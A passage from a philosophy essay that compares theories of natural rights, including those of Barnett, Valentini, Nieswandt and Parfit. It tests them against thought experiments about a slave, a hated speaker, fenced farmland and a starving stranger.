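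Hart had used an argument of this form with a more modest goal. He began with the facts that resources are limited and that people are vulnerable, roughly equal in power, only somewhat altruistic, and limited in understanding and willpower. He argued that if such people want to survive, they need rules against violence, a way of creating obligations, some kind of property (not necessarily owned by individuals), and sanctions for those who cheat. Barnett reaches a stronger conclusion partly because his goal includes more than survival.

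The comparison with engineering makes natural law somewhat less mysterious. People who ask where natural rights are located don't ask this about the principles of bridge-building. The comparison also suggests a limit to what natural rights can determine, since many bridge designs can carry the same load. Barnett accepts that the rights he defends are abstract and that many sets of laws are consistent with them.

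Castles are a more awkward example than bridges, because an engineer can build a castle that protects only the people inside. In the town with five slaves, the other ninety-five people want to live in peace with one another. Given human nature, they need rules against killing and robbing each other, but they don't need to extend these rules to the slaves. The slaves might rebel, but the others may think that risk worth taking.

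Barnett can answer this because he takes the common good to be that each person can pursue happiness, peace and prosperity while living close to others, rather than a total. The slaves can't do this, so the town fails to reach the goal however happy the majority is. This protects the slaves better than Mill's argument did. It also doesn't assume a right, since one can think it good that each person be able to pursue happiness without thinking that anybody owes it to her. But the protection comes from including each person in the goal, not from the facts about human nature. The goal also doesn't settle what the surgeon should do in the transplant case, where no choice lets all six people live.

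The ninety-five could also reject the goal. Barnett replies with an argument from the British philosopher Philippa Foot, who doubted that moral rules give people reasons regardless of what they care about. Telling an amoral person emphatically that she "ought" to care about morality will not make her care. So Barnett thinks the objection counts no more against his account of rights than against anyone else's.

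He is right that no theory can make a slaveholder listen, but a rule can apply to people who ignore it. "If you want to be there by noon, take the early train" doesn't apply to someone who has decided to stay at home. But most people think that a slaveholder acts wrongly even if he has no wish to live in peace with his slaves on equal terms.

Barnett also argues that lawmakers contradict themselves if they violate rights that the common good requires. They usually claim that people have a moral duty to obey the law because it serves the common good, and in the United States they swear to uphold a constitution whose stated aims include justice and the general welfare. This is a good objection to a hypocritical legislature, but it doesn't affect an owner who openly keeps slaves because it suits him, since he makes no such claim.

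### Did natural lawyers rely on utility?

The legal scholar Richard Epstein (2002) thinks that arguments about consequences have always been part of the natural law tradition. His example in *Principles for a Free Society* is William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist. Blackstone called property a gift of the creator, but he also explained that people need it because nobody would bother to make a tent or a coat if a stranger could take it as soon as the maker stepped outside or undressed.

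For such writers, God's will made the rules binding, and the rules' usefulness was evidence of God's wisdom. Epstein argues that when people stopped relying on God, usefulness could justify the rules by itself. In *Utilitarian Foundations of Natural Law*, Epstein (1989) also explains why a utilitarian would want strict rules. Doing justice in each case raises enforcement costs, so simple, categorical rules can be the better choice.

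This is convincing as an account of property, but the change of foundation matters more for killing. If people are God's workmanship, as Locke believed, the surgeon may not destroy one of them to save five others. Once usefulness replaces God as the foundation, she may ask whether the killing would be useful. So a utilitarian can adopt the rule against killing, but can't make it as strong as it was for Locke.

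Epstein also quotes the Roman jurist Gaius, who distinguished the law peculiar to one people from the law that natural reason establishes and that "is followed by all peoples alike". Roman lawyers put slavery in the second group, although some admitted that it was contrary to nature. If slavery was as widespread as they thought, a practice's presence in every society is poor evidence that it respects natural rights.

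### Valentini on duties without rights

The political philosopher Laura Valentini thinks that morality before custom contains duties but no rights. In *There are no natural rights* (2017), she defines a right as the standing to demand that somebody perform a duty. Demanding something, unlike asking for it, implies that one could threaten a penalty or use force if necessary.

In her main example, two flatmates have agreed on a fair rota for the housework. Tonight it is one flatmate's turn to wash the dishes, but she has a fever. The other has nothing better to do and ought to help. But if the sick flatmate orders the healthy one to wash the dishes, the healthy one can reasonably ask what gives her the authority. Because of the rota, only the healthy flatmate could have standing to demand that the dishes be washed, although it would be unkind to insist.

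Valentini concludes that the sick flatmate's interest in resting is enough to create a duty but not a right, and that the right comes from the rota. The rota is a "positive norm", a rule that enough people accept and know that others accept. She then argues that every right needs such a norm. One might object that more important interests, such as the interest in staying alive, create rights by themselves. She replies that greater importance can make a duty weightier, but that this doesn't explain how it could add the standing to make demands, which is a different kind of thing.

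Accepted norms have moral force only if they are compatible with natural duties, which include duties not to harm, oppress or exploit others. People who respect such norms also respect the commitments of those who live by them. These norms can give rights to infants, whose guardians make demands on their behalf. Valentini says that if it makes no sense to give standing to someone who can't use it, the guardians hold the rights, but a person who mistreats the infant still wrongs the infant.

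Valentini's view is less radical than her paper's title suggests. She accepts that a person can wrong someone in particular before there are any norms, which on Hohfeld's definition means that the victim already has a claim-right. Valentini prefers to use "right" more narrowly, but admits that her argument does not threaten natural rights if the word just means a duty that comes from someone's moral status.

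Valentini's substantive claim is that nobody naturally has standing to make demands, but the flatmates example is doubtful evidence for this because the sick flatmate tries to command another person's labour. Someone who tells an attacker to let go of her arm is trying to control only her own body, and Quinn would say that this control is fitting. Valentini replies that appeals to what is fitting merely assert the right. She thinks they seem convincing because people in liberal democracies have grown up with norms that give everyone standing to make such demands.

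### Nieswandt's circle

The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt reaches a similar conclusion in *Do Rights Exist by Convention or by Nature?* (2016) by asking how people justify rights. Suppose you ask why you may not take a certain bicycle, and the answer is that it is Jane's. If you then ask what it means for the bicycle to be Jane's, the answer is that nobody else may take it without her permission. So the right justifies the same duties it consists in. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, Nieswandt credits Hume with discovering this circle.

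The rules of games have the same structure. A football player may not receive the ball in a certain position because she would be offside, and being offside means being in a position where she may not receive it. People don't generally find this circularity troubling, because the rule belongs to a practice. Nieswandt thinks rights are like this too, unless somebody can justify them without circular reasoning.

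She argues that the existing attempts fail. Suppose a rich man's parents meant to leave him some valuables, and you could secretly give them to a struggling orphanage. He seems to have a right to them even though the orphanage would benefit more, so good consequences can't be what gives him the right. Philosophers who appeal to freedom face a different problem. If your neighbours secretly live in your house while you are on holiday, knowing that you won't return early, and leave everything as they found it, they violate your right without stopping you from doing anything. If freedom is said to include control over your own house, the explanation already assumes your right to the house.

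These are good objections, but most of her examples involve property rights, which are the most plausibly conventional. She also excludes theories that start from self-ownership because they don't justify it. That is fair if every right needs a justification, but a foundational right would not need one. A right that nobody can derive could be either conventional or foundational.

*The Natural Right of Property* argues that people have a natural right that others not prevent them from making things their own. This right can take the form of a right that others follow the rules of a justifiable property system. Convention then determines that a bicycle is Jane's, and the natural right explains why others owe it to her to respect the convention. This accounts well for the variety of property systems, but it doesn't derive natural rights from premises that mention no rights, because the argument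 starts from one.

### A slave whom every custom ignores

Suppose Ruth is born a slave in a society whose laws, religion and customs all permit slavery. Her owner beats her and sells her son. No free person thinks her owner has done anything unusual.

The customs of this society may settle disputes among free people very well, but they give Ruth no empirical natural right. Hasnas also believes in natural moral duties, so he can still criticise her owner. According to the Claremont Review of Books, these duties seem to include acting on others only with their consent. That duty does not come from custom or from the value of peace, so if the owner owes it to Ruth, she has a right that does not depend on social practice.

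Barnett can go further because he distinguishes legal rights from "background rights", which people have whether or not any legal system recognises them. If a good society must let each person pursue happiness, Ruth has a background right to be free, and nobody has a moral duty to obey the laws that keep her a slave. But Barnett can't derive either conclusion from what her owner wants.

Nieswandt's theory also allows people to condemn slavery. She holds that a right creates a moral obligation only if the practice behind it is justified, and that further conventions can't justify every practice. She leaves open whether the justification should come from human needs, good consequences or something else. If slavery is unjustified, the owner's right to Ruth's labour has no moral force, so Ruth may run away and her neighbours may hide her.

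But the owner's lack of a right doesn't give Ruth one. She is at liberty to escape, but no practice gives her a claim-right against him. Nieswandt treats having a right and being owed a duty as the same thing, so on this view the owner doesn't owe it to Ruth to free her, and he doesn't wrong her even if he acts wrongly. Nieswandt could avoid this conclusion by appealing to the practices that Ruth's society ought to have, but then Ruth's right would no longer depend on any actual convention.

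Valentini can say that the owner wrongs Ruth terribly, because he violates duties that rest on her interests. Ruth may also fight him. Valentini argues that a victim has no duty not to hurt an attacker, because such a duty would demand too much of the victim. But on this view Ruth lacks the standing to demand her freedom, which Valentini admits is hard to accept.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined Nowheresville, where people do their duties but nobody can claim anything from anyone else. He thought its inhabitants would lack a kind of dignity. Valentini replies that a status can be valuable without existing naturally. Citizenship, for example, is valuable, but nobody is a citizen before there is a state. She also asks what good an unrecognised right does for someone in a prison camp.

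Having the standing to make demands may not help Ruth in the camp, but it could matter later. Suppose she escapes to a country that has no rules about what happened abroad, and years afterwards she meets her former owner. She is no longer in danger, so self-defence isn't relevant. She demands her unpaid wages and the name of the man who bought her son. On Valentini's view, the owner may have a duty to give her both, but since no norm gives Ruth the standing to demand them, he could ask what gives her the authority, as the healthy flatmate did. The question was reasonable from the flatmate but would be grotesque from the owner, and Valentini has to attribute that reaction to the norms people happen to have grown up with. That explanation fits slaves badly, since many demanded their freedom in societies whose norms gave them no standing to do so.

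## Do the different derivations reach the same rights?

Most of these theories imply that Ruth's owner acts wrongly, even if they differ on whether she can demand her wages. But slavery is an extreme case, and theories that have the same implications about it may still differ on which other rights people have.

Imagine an island with a village of 1,000 people. The families who arrived first have fenced off all the farmland. One villager, Greta, stands in the square every morning and says that the village's patron saint never existed, and everyone else hates hearing it. Then Harry arrives by boat, starving and with no money. May the villagers silence Greta? May the first families keep Harry off the land for good? Does he have a right to be fed? Few philosophers have discussed all three questions, so we often have to infer their answers from their premises.

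### The hated speaker

Someone who starts from rights will say that the villagers must let Greta speak. On Kamm's view, silencing her would imply that having a mind and the means to express it gives nobody a right to speak. This answer stays the same however many people Greta annoys.

Contractualists reach the same answer by comparing Greta's loss with each villager's annoyance separately. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks people have reason to insist on basic rights because these give them "important forms of protection and control over their own lives". Hearing an unwelcome speech in the square is less serious than losing that control. But if Greta shouted her opinions at a child's funeral, the parents' complaint might be as serious as hers.

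Rule consequentialists add up the villagers' annoyance, but they usually conclude that a power to silence people does more harm than good. Bentham and his followers campaigned for a free press. In *The Dangers of Natural Rights*, Tuck contrasts them with the first generation of natural rights theorists, including Hobbes and the Dutch jurist Grotius, who defended slavery and absolute government.

But the rule consequentialist's answer depends on what the villagers are like. McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit’s ‘Triple Theory’ and its Troubles*, imagine a society whose members enjoy bear-baiting so much that stamping it out would be prohibitively difficult. The best rules for that society would allow it. If it were equally difficult to teach the villagers to put up with blasphemy, the best rules for the village might let them silence Greta.

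Contractarian theories give Greta less protection. Narveson would forbid the villagers to use force against someone peaceful, because everyone gains from a general peace. But 999 people who can silence one woman without risk gain little by promising not to. Convention-based theories protect her only if the village has a custom of letting people talk. A custom of silencing blasphemers could be just as stable, since anyone who defended Greta might be silenced next.

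### The fenced island

Convention-based theories give a clearer answer about land. Harry can see who possesses each field, and he will usually do worse by fighting for one than by keeping away, so a custom of leaving the fields to the first families is likely to last. This account explains why he stays out and why the families come to think he ought to, but it doesn't establish whether he would wrong a family by planting beans in a corner of its field.

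Theorists who start from rights disagree with one another. Nozick would probably side with the families, and left-libertarians with Harry. Both sides believe that people own themselves, but this doesn't settle who owns the fields.

Under a contractarian bargain, Harry gets whatever terms he can negotiate. Gauthier's proviso seems to help him surprisingly little, because the families gain nothing by turning him away compared with his never having come. They would have the whole island either way.

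An argument by the British philosopher Derek Parfit is more useful to Harry. In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2004) considers goods that nobody owns or has a special claim to, and that do the same total good however people divide them. He asks which principle each person could rationally choose if she could decide what everybody would accept. Everyone could rationally choose equal shares, and nobody could rationally choose a principle that gave her less than an equal share. Any other principle gives somebody less, so equal shares is the only principle that everyone could rationally choose.

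Parfit answers the objection that generous people often accept smaller shares by distinguishing between choosing a principle and making a gift. A woman might kindly let a stranger have more than she has. But it would not be generous of her to choose a principle that gave women smaller shares, because she would impose the same loss on all other women.

If Harry and the families had landed on the same day, this would be a strong argument for dividing the island equally. But the families have already drained the fields, and the harvest may fall if they expect to lose land to every new arrival. They also deny that the land is unowned, which is the point in dispute.

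A contractualist would probably let the families keep their farms, provided they helped people who have none. Harry's complaint about a rule that leaves him with nothing for life is more serious than a family's complaint about giving up a tenth of its harvest. Rawls thought the role of personal property was to give people a material basis for independence and self-respect, which Harry needs as much as the families do.

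Rule consequentialists might recommend a similar arrangement, because secure ownership encourages farmers to improve their fields and a tax on land can support the landless. How high the tax should be depends on how much it would reduce the families' harvests.

### The starving stranger

Contractualists can say most confidently that the villagers must feed Harry, because a loaf of bread costs a household very little and he will die without food. Rule consequentialists agree. But Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, points out that rules that require more self-sacrifice take more effort to teach. So the best rules would probably not require the villagers to give until they were as poor as Harry.

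Theorists who start from rights also disagree. Gewirth's right to well-being includes food, whereas many libertarians recognise only rights against interference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Onora O'Neill raised a difficulty for natural rights to goods and services. Even without institutions, everyone knows what a right against assault requires and who has to respect it. But if Harry lives in a village with a thousand other people and has a natural right to food, it is unclear who owes it to him. If each villager owes him dinner, he can claim a thousand dinners, but if nobody in particular does, each can wait for somebody else to feed him.

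One could answer that the villagers jointly owe Harry his dinner, and that each must do her part to make sure somebody provides it. This works in a village where people can talk to one another. It is less helpful for a famine on another continent, where potential helpers may have no way to divide up the work. A right to food may then amount to a right that people set up institutions to supply it.

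In *Of Chickens and Eggs*, Barnett (1989) argues instead that people should not use the institutions that keep order to solve other problems if this seriously weakens them. He compares doing so to taking material from a building's foundations to add floors at the top. But a government also has to spend money to protect people from assault, and it could perhaps feed Harry for less than it spends on courts. Barnett himself says that a very well-designed building can tolerate a little of this, and feeding one man is unlikely to make the village collapse.

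Under a contractarian bargain, Harry gets food if he is strong enough to work in return, but not if he has nothing to offer. Customs of sharing food are also most likely to develop among neighbours who can return the favour, so a stranger passing through can't count on being fed.

| Theory | May the villagers silence Greta? | May the first families keep all the land? | Does Harry have a right to food? | How firmly does the theory support its answers? |
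|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-first | No | Disputed | Disputed | Firmly on speech; otherwise it depends on which rights one starts with |
| Rule consequentialist | Almost never | Probably, if they pay a tax | Yes, up to a limit | Fairly firmly on speech and food, but all three answers depend on the effects |
| Contractarian | Not if she can make it costly | Yes, if they can hold it | Only if he has something to offer | Weakly for anyone with little power |
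| Contractualist | No | Not without doing something for Harry | Yes | Firmly on speech and food, less so on land |
| Convention-based | It depends on custom | Usually | It depends on custom | Fairly firmly on which customs will last, but not on whether they are just |

### Parfit's mountain

Three of the five theories protect Greta in nearly all circumstances. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued for a much wider agreement, in which the best forms of rule consequentialism, Kantian ethics and Scanlon's contractualism support the same principles. He described their defenders as climbing the same mountain from different sides. If people reach the same principles from such different starting points, that seems to be a reason to trust those principles.

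The central part of the argument, which Parfit had already set out in his earlier lecture, goes from Kantian ethics to rule consequentialism. In his version of Kant's test, each person imagines that she can choose the principles everybody will accept. She knows who she is, but doesn't have to reach a deal with anyone, so nobody has any bargaining power. The steps are roughly these:

1. People ought to follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everybody to accept.
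2. Someone who knows the relevant facts can rationally choose whatever she has sufficient reason to choose.
3. Everyone has sufficient reason to choose the principles whose acceptance would make things go best, judged impartially.
4. No significantly different principles are ones that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
5. So people ought to follow the principles whose acceptance would make things go best. This is rule consequentialism.

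The third step seems doubtful, because the best principles may be terrible for some people. Parfit imagines a woman called Blue, who will die young if everyone accepts these principles, as will the people she loves. But the principles will apply to many billions of people, and he supposes that they would save several million others from dying young. Even if Blue cares about a stranger's life only a millionth as much as about her own, several million strangers' lives together count for more than hers, so she has sufficient reason to choose the principles that save them. Parfit needs only the claim that she could rationally choose them, and he doesn't think she has to.

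The fourth step relies on people who would do much worse under some other set of principles. They have personal reasons to reject that set, and also impartial reasons, since it would be worse for many more people. So they could not rationally choose it.

Parfit tells people to set aside their beliefs about which acts are wrong while they choose, so his premises don't include any rights. He also thinks the Kantian starting point helps rule consequentialists explain why someone should keep to a rule when breaking it would do more good. They can now say that everyone could rationally choose the rule, as well as that it has good effects.

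This gives the surgeon a new reason to follow the best rules, but doesn't change what those rules are. Parfit believes that a person has sufficient reason to give up her life to save two strangers. So the healthy person could rationally choose a principle that lets surgeons kill her to save five, if its acceptance would make things go best. As in other forms of rule consequentialism, she is protected because people's acceptance of such a principle would probably have bad effects.

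### Did the theories agree, or did Parfit make them agree?

McNaughton and Rawling object that it is no surprise if the theories agree after Parfit has modified them to do so. Kant thought that practical reasons depend on what people can rationally will, whereas Parfit's Kantian starts with independent reasons and uses them to decide what people can rationally will.

Hooker explains that Scanlon's theory must also change, because it can't reach the same principles as the other two while it forbids adding up different individuals' complaints. That restriction protected the technician from the football fans, and it also lets a contractualist ignore the villagers' total annoyance with Greta. Without it, agreement with rule consequentialism is much easier to reach but much weaker evidence.

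Although Hooker defends rule consequentialism, he doesn't find the agreement surprising either. Philosophers usually look for the version of a theory that best fits their moral convictions, so their favourite versions of different theories naturally resemble one another. He points out that Parfit could have added common-sense morality to his list, and perhaps a theory based on virtue. His *Must Kantian Contractualism and Rule-consequentialism Converge?* (2014) finds little realistic prospect that the Kantian and rule-consequentialist theories will agree unless the same impartial reasons determine which rules each selects. In that case, their agreement would not be independent evidence for those rules.

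Another problem is that Parfit's Kantian test assumes that everyone accepts the rules. A rule against ever using force might be excellent if everyone accepted it, but disastrous if one person in ten rejected it. *Climb every mountain?* (2009) argues that Parfit's argument is unsound partly because he misunderstands how rule consequentialists should treat different levels of acceptance.

Theories that agree about familiar cases can also disagree about unfamiliar ones. McNaughton and Rawling describe a world whose people are so cruel that teaching them not to enjoy gladiatorial contests would do more harm than good. Rule consequentialism might permit the killings in these contests there, but someone who believes in a natural right to life thinks they are wrong in any world. So even if the two sides agreed about every actual killing, they would not believe in the same right.

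### Checking one method against another

Barnett treats reasoning from rights and reasoning from consequences as two fallible methods, neither of which takes priority. He suggests that people use each to check the other, without trying to merge the theories into one. Similarly, someone who has added a column of figures from top to bottom may add it again from bottom to top. If the totals match, she can be more confident in the result, and if they don't, she should look for a mistake.

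The value of such a check depends on whether the two methods make the same mistakes. Suppose each method answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be correct in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are correct about 94% of the time (64 cases out of 68). If one method copies the other, they always agree, and they are still correct only 80% of the time.

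Barnett uses a rule in contract law to show how the methods can work together. Courts traditionally enforced a promise only if the person who made it got something in exchange. Suppose an uncle promises in writing to pay for his niece's studies, and she gives up her job to enrol. He has asked for nothing in return, so under a strict version of the rule he owes her nothing. Results like this made lawyers suspect the rule was too narrow. Barnett thinks reasoning from rights then shows how to repair it. A bargain matters because it is evidence that someone agreed to be bound, and there can be other evidence of this, such as a formal document.

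Reasoning from consequences can also correct an argument about rights. During the conflict in Northern Ireland, the British government suspended jury trials in terrorism cases. Supporters argued that a government's first duty is to protect its citizens' lives, and that juries were letting killers go free. Tuck points out that a utilitarian can count other losses as well, such as people's sense that they have some control over the courts. These losses are hard to express as violations of anyone's right to life. Nozick could reply that the supporters should have treated the right to life as a constraint rather than a goal, but it is still worth asking, as the utilitarian does, what else is lost when juries are suspended.

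It is doubtful, however, that the two methods are independent. Barnett reports the philosopher Loren Lomasky's suggestion that the agreement between them may be "bogus". Believers in natural rights may be making rough guesses about consequences, or consequentialists may be trying to justify rights they already accept. Barnett takes this possibility seriously but assumes for the rest of his essay that the agreement is genuine.

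Lomasky's suspicion has some historical support. According to Liberty Matters' *Were Natural-Rights Theorists Consequentialists?*, consequences were indispensable to the major classical-liberal theories of justice. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, for example, held that people must observe the rules of justice because society can't survive without them and everyone needs society. A modern economist who agrees with Vattel that secure property makes people better off is partly repeating Vattel's reasoning.

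Barnett also says that both methods start from existing practice, especially court decisions. A mistake in that practice can therefore affect both. In a society that has always had slaves, one writer may defend slavery by appealing to the owners' property rights and another by calculating what the harvest would lose without slave labour, but their agreement would be poor evidence that slavery is just.

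When the methods disagree, Barnett advises people to act cautiously and look for the source of the conflict. This advice is sensible for a legislature, which can wait a year before changing a law, but the surgeon has to decide tonight. If caution means leaving the healthy person alone, then rights take priority in practice, and Barnett needs a reason for that priority beyond the fact that both methods are fallible.

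### Choosing the facts to fit the right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Frey and the legal scholar Mark Tushnet with the related objection that instrumental theorists can fit their predictions to the rights they already favour. Even an honest theorist may do this.

Suppose that the villagers are considering a rule that lets them ban hated speakers. Each ban spares them 1,000 units of annoyance in total. But a banned speaker sometimes knows something important, and silencing her then costs the village 20,000 units. If this happens in a proportion e of cases, the average ban does more good than harm when

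1,000 > 20,000e,

which means that e must be below 5%. A friend of free speech may estimate e at 10%, and a censor may put it at 2%. Neither has measured it, so both can derive the conclusion they started with.

Either estimate could still be correct, since people can believe true things for bad reasons. A wide range of plausible estimates also sometimes leads to the same answer. The case for free speech, for example, would come out the same for any value of e from 10% to 40%. The objection is most damaging where small changes in the estimates reverse the result, as they probably would for the tax on the first families' land.

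Other theorists can adjust their premises too. Parfit notes that Rawls could have told people behind the veil of ignorance to assume equal chances, which would have been just as impartial. Rawls might reject the assumption because it leads to utilitarian conclusions that conflict with strong moral beliefs. But he could not then use the choice behind the veil to justify those beliefs. Similarly, if a rule consequentialist sets e at 10% because she is sure Greta has a right to speak, her calculation gives her no further reason to believe in the right.

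She can guard against this by writing down her estimates, and her measure of a good result, before she works out which rights they support. Getting the estimates from someone who doesn't know what they are for would be even better. She should also use the same assumptions throughout. If she thinks officials are too biased to decide who may speak, she can't assume they will be fair when they decide who needs food or land, unless she can explain the difference.

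She also has to accept results she dislikes. Parfit describes a choice between two ways of using scarce medical resources. Under the first, a man called Green lives to 25 and a thousand other people live to 80. Under the second, Green lives to 26 and the others live only to 30. Green is the worst off either way, so under maximin only his lifespan counts, and the second option is better. Rawls agreed that such results are unacceptable, and applied the rule only to the basic structure of society. That restriction may be justified, but he needs a reason for it beyond avoiding results like this one.

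MacAskill and his co-authors are unlikely to have chosen their premises to fit common opinion, since one of their replies to the transplant case is to accept the killing. But a theorist who accepts every unwelcome result will never discover that one of her premises is false. She should decide before doing the calculation which unwelcome results she would accept and which would make her give up a premise.
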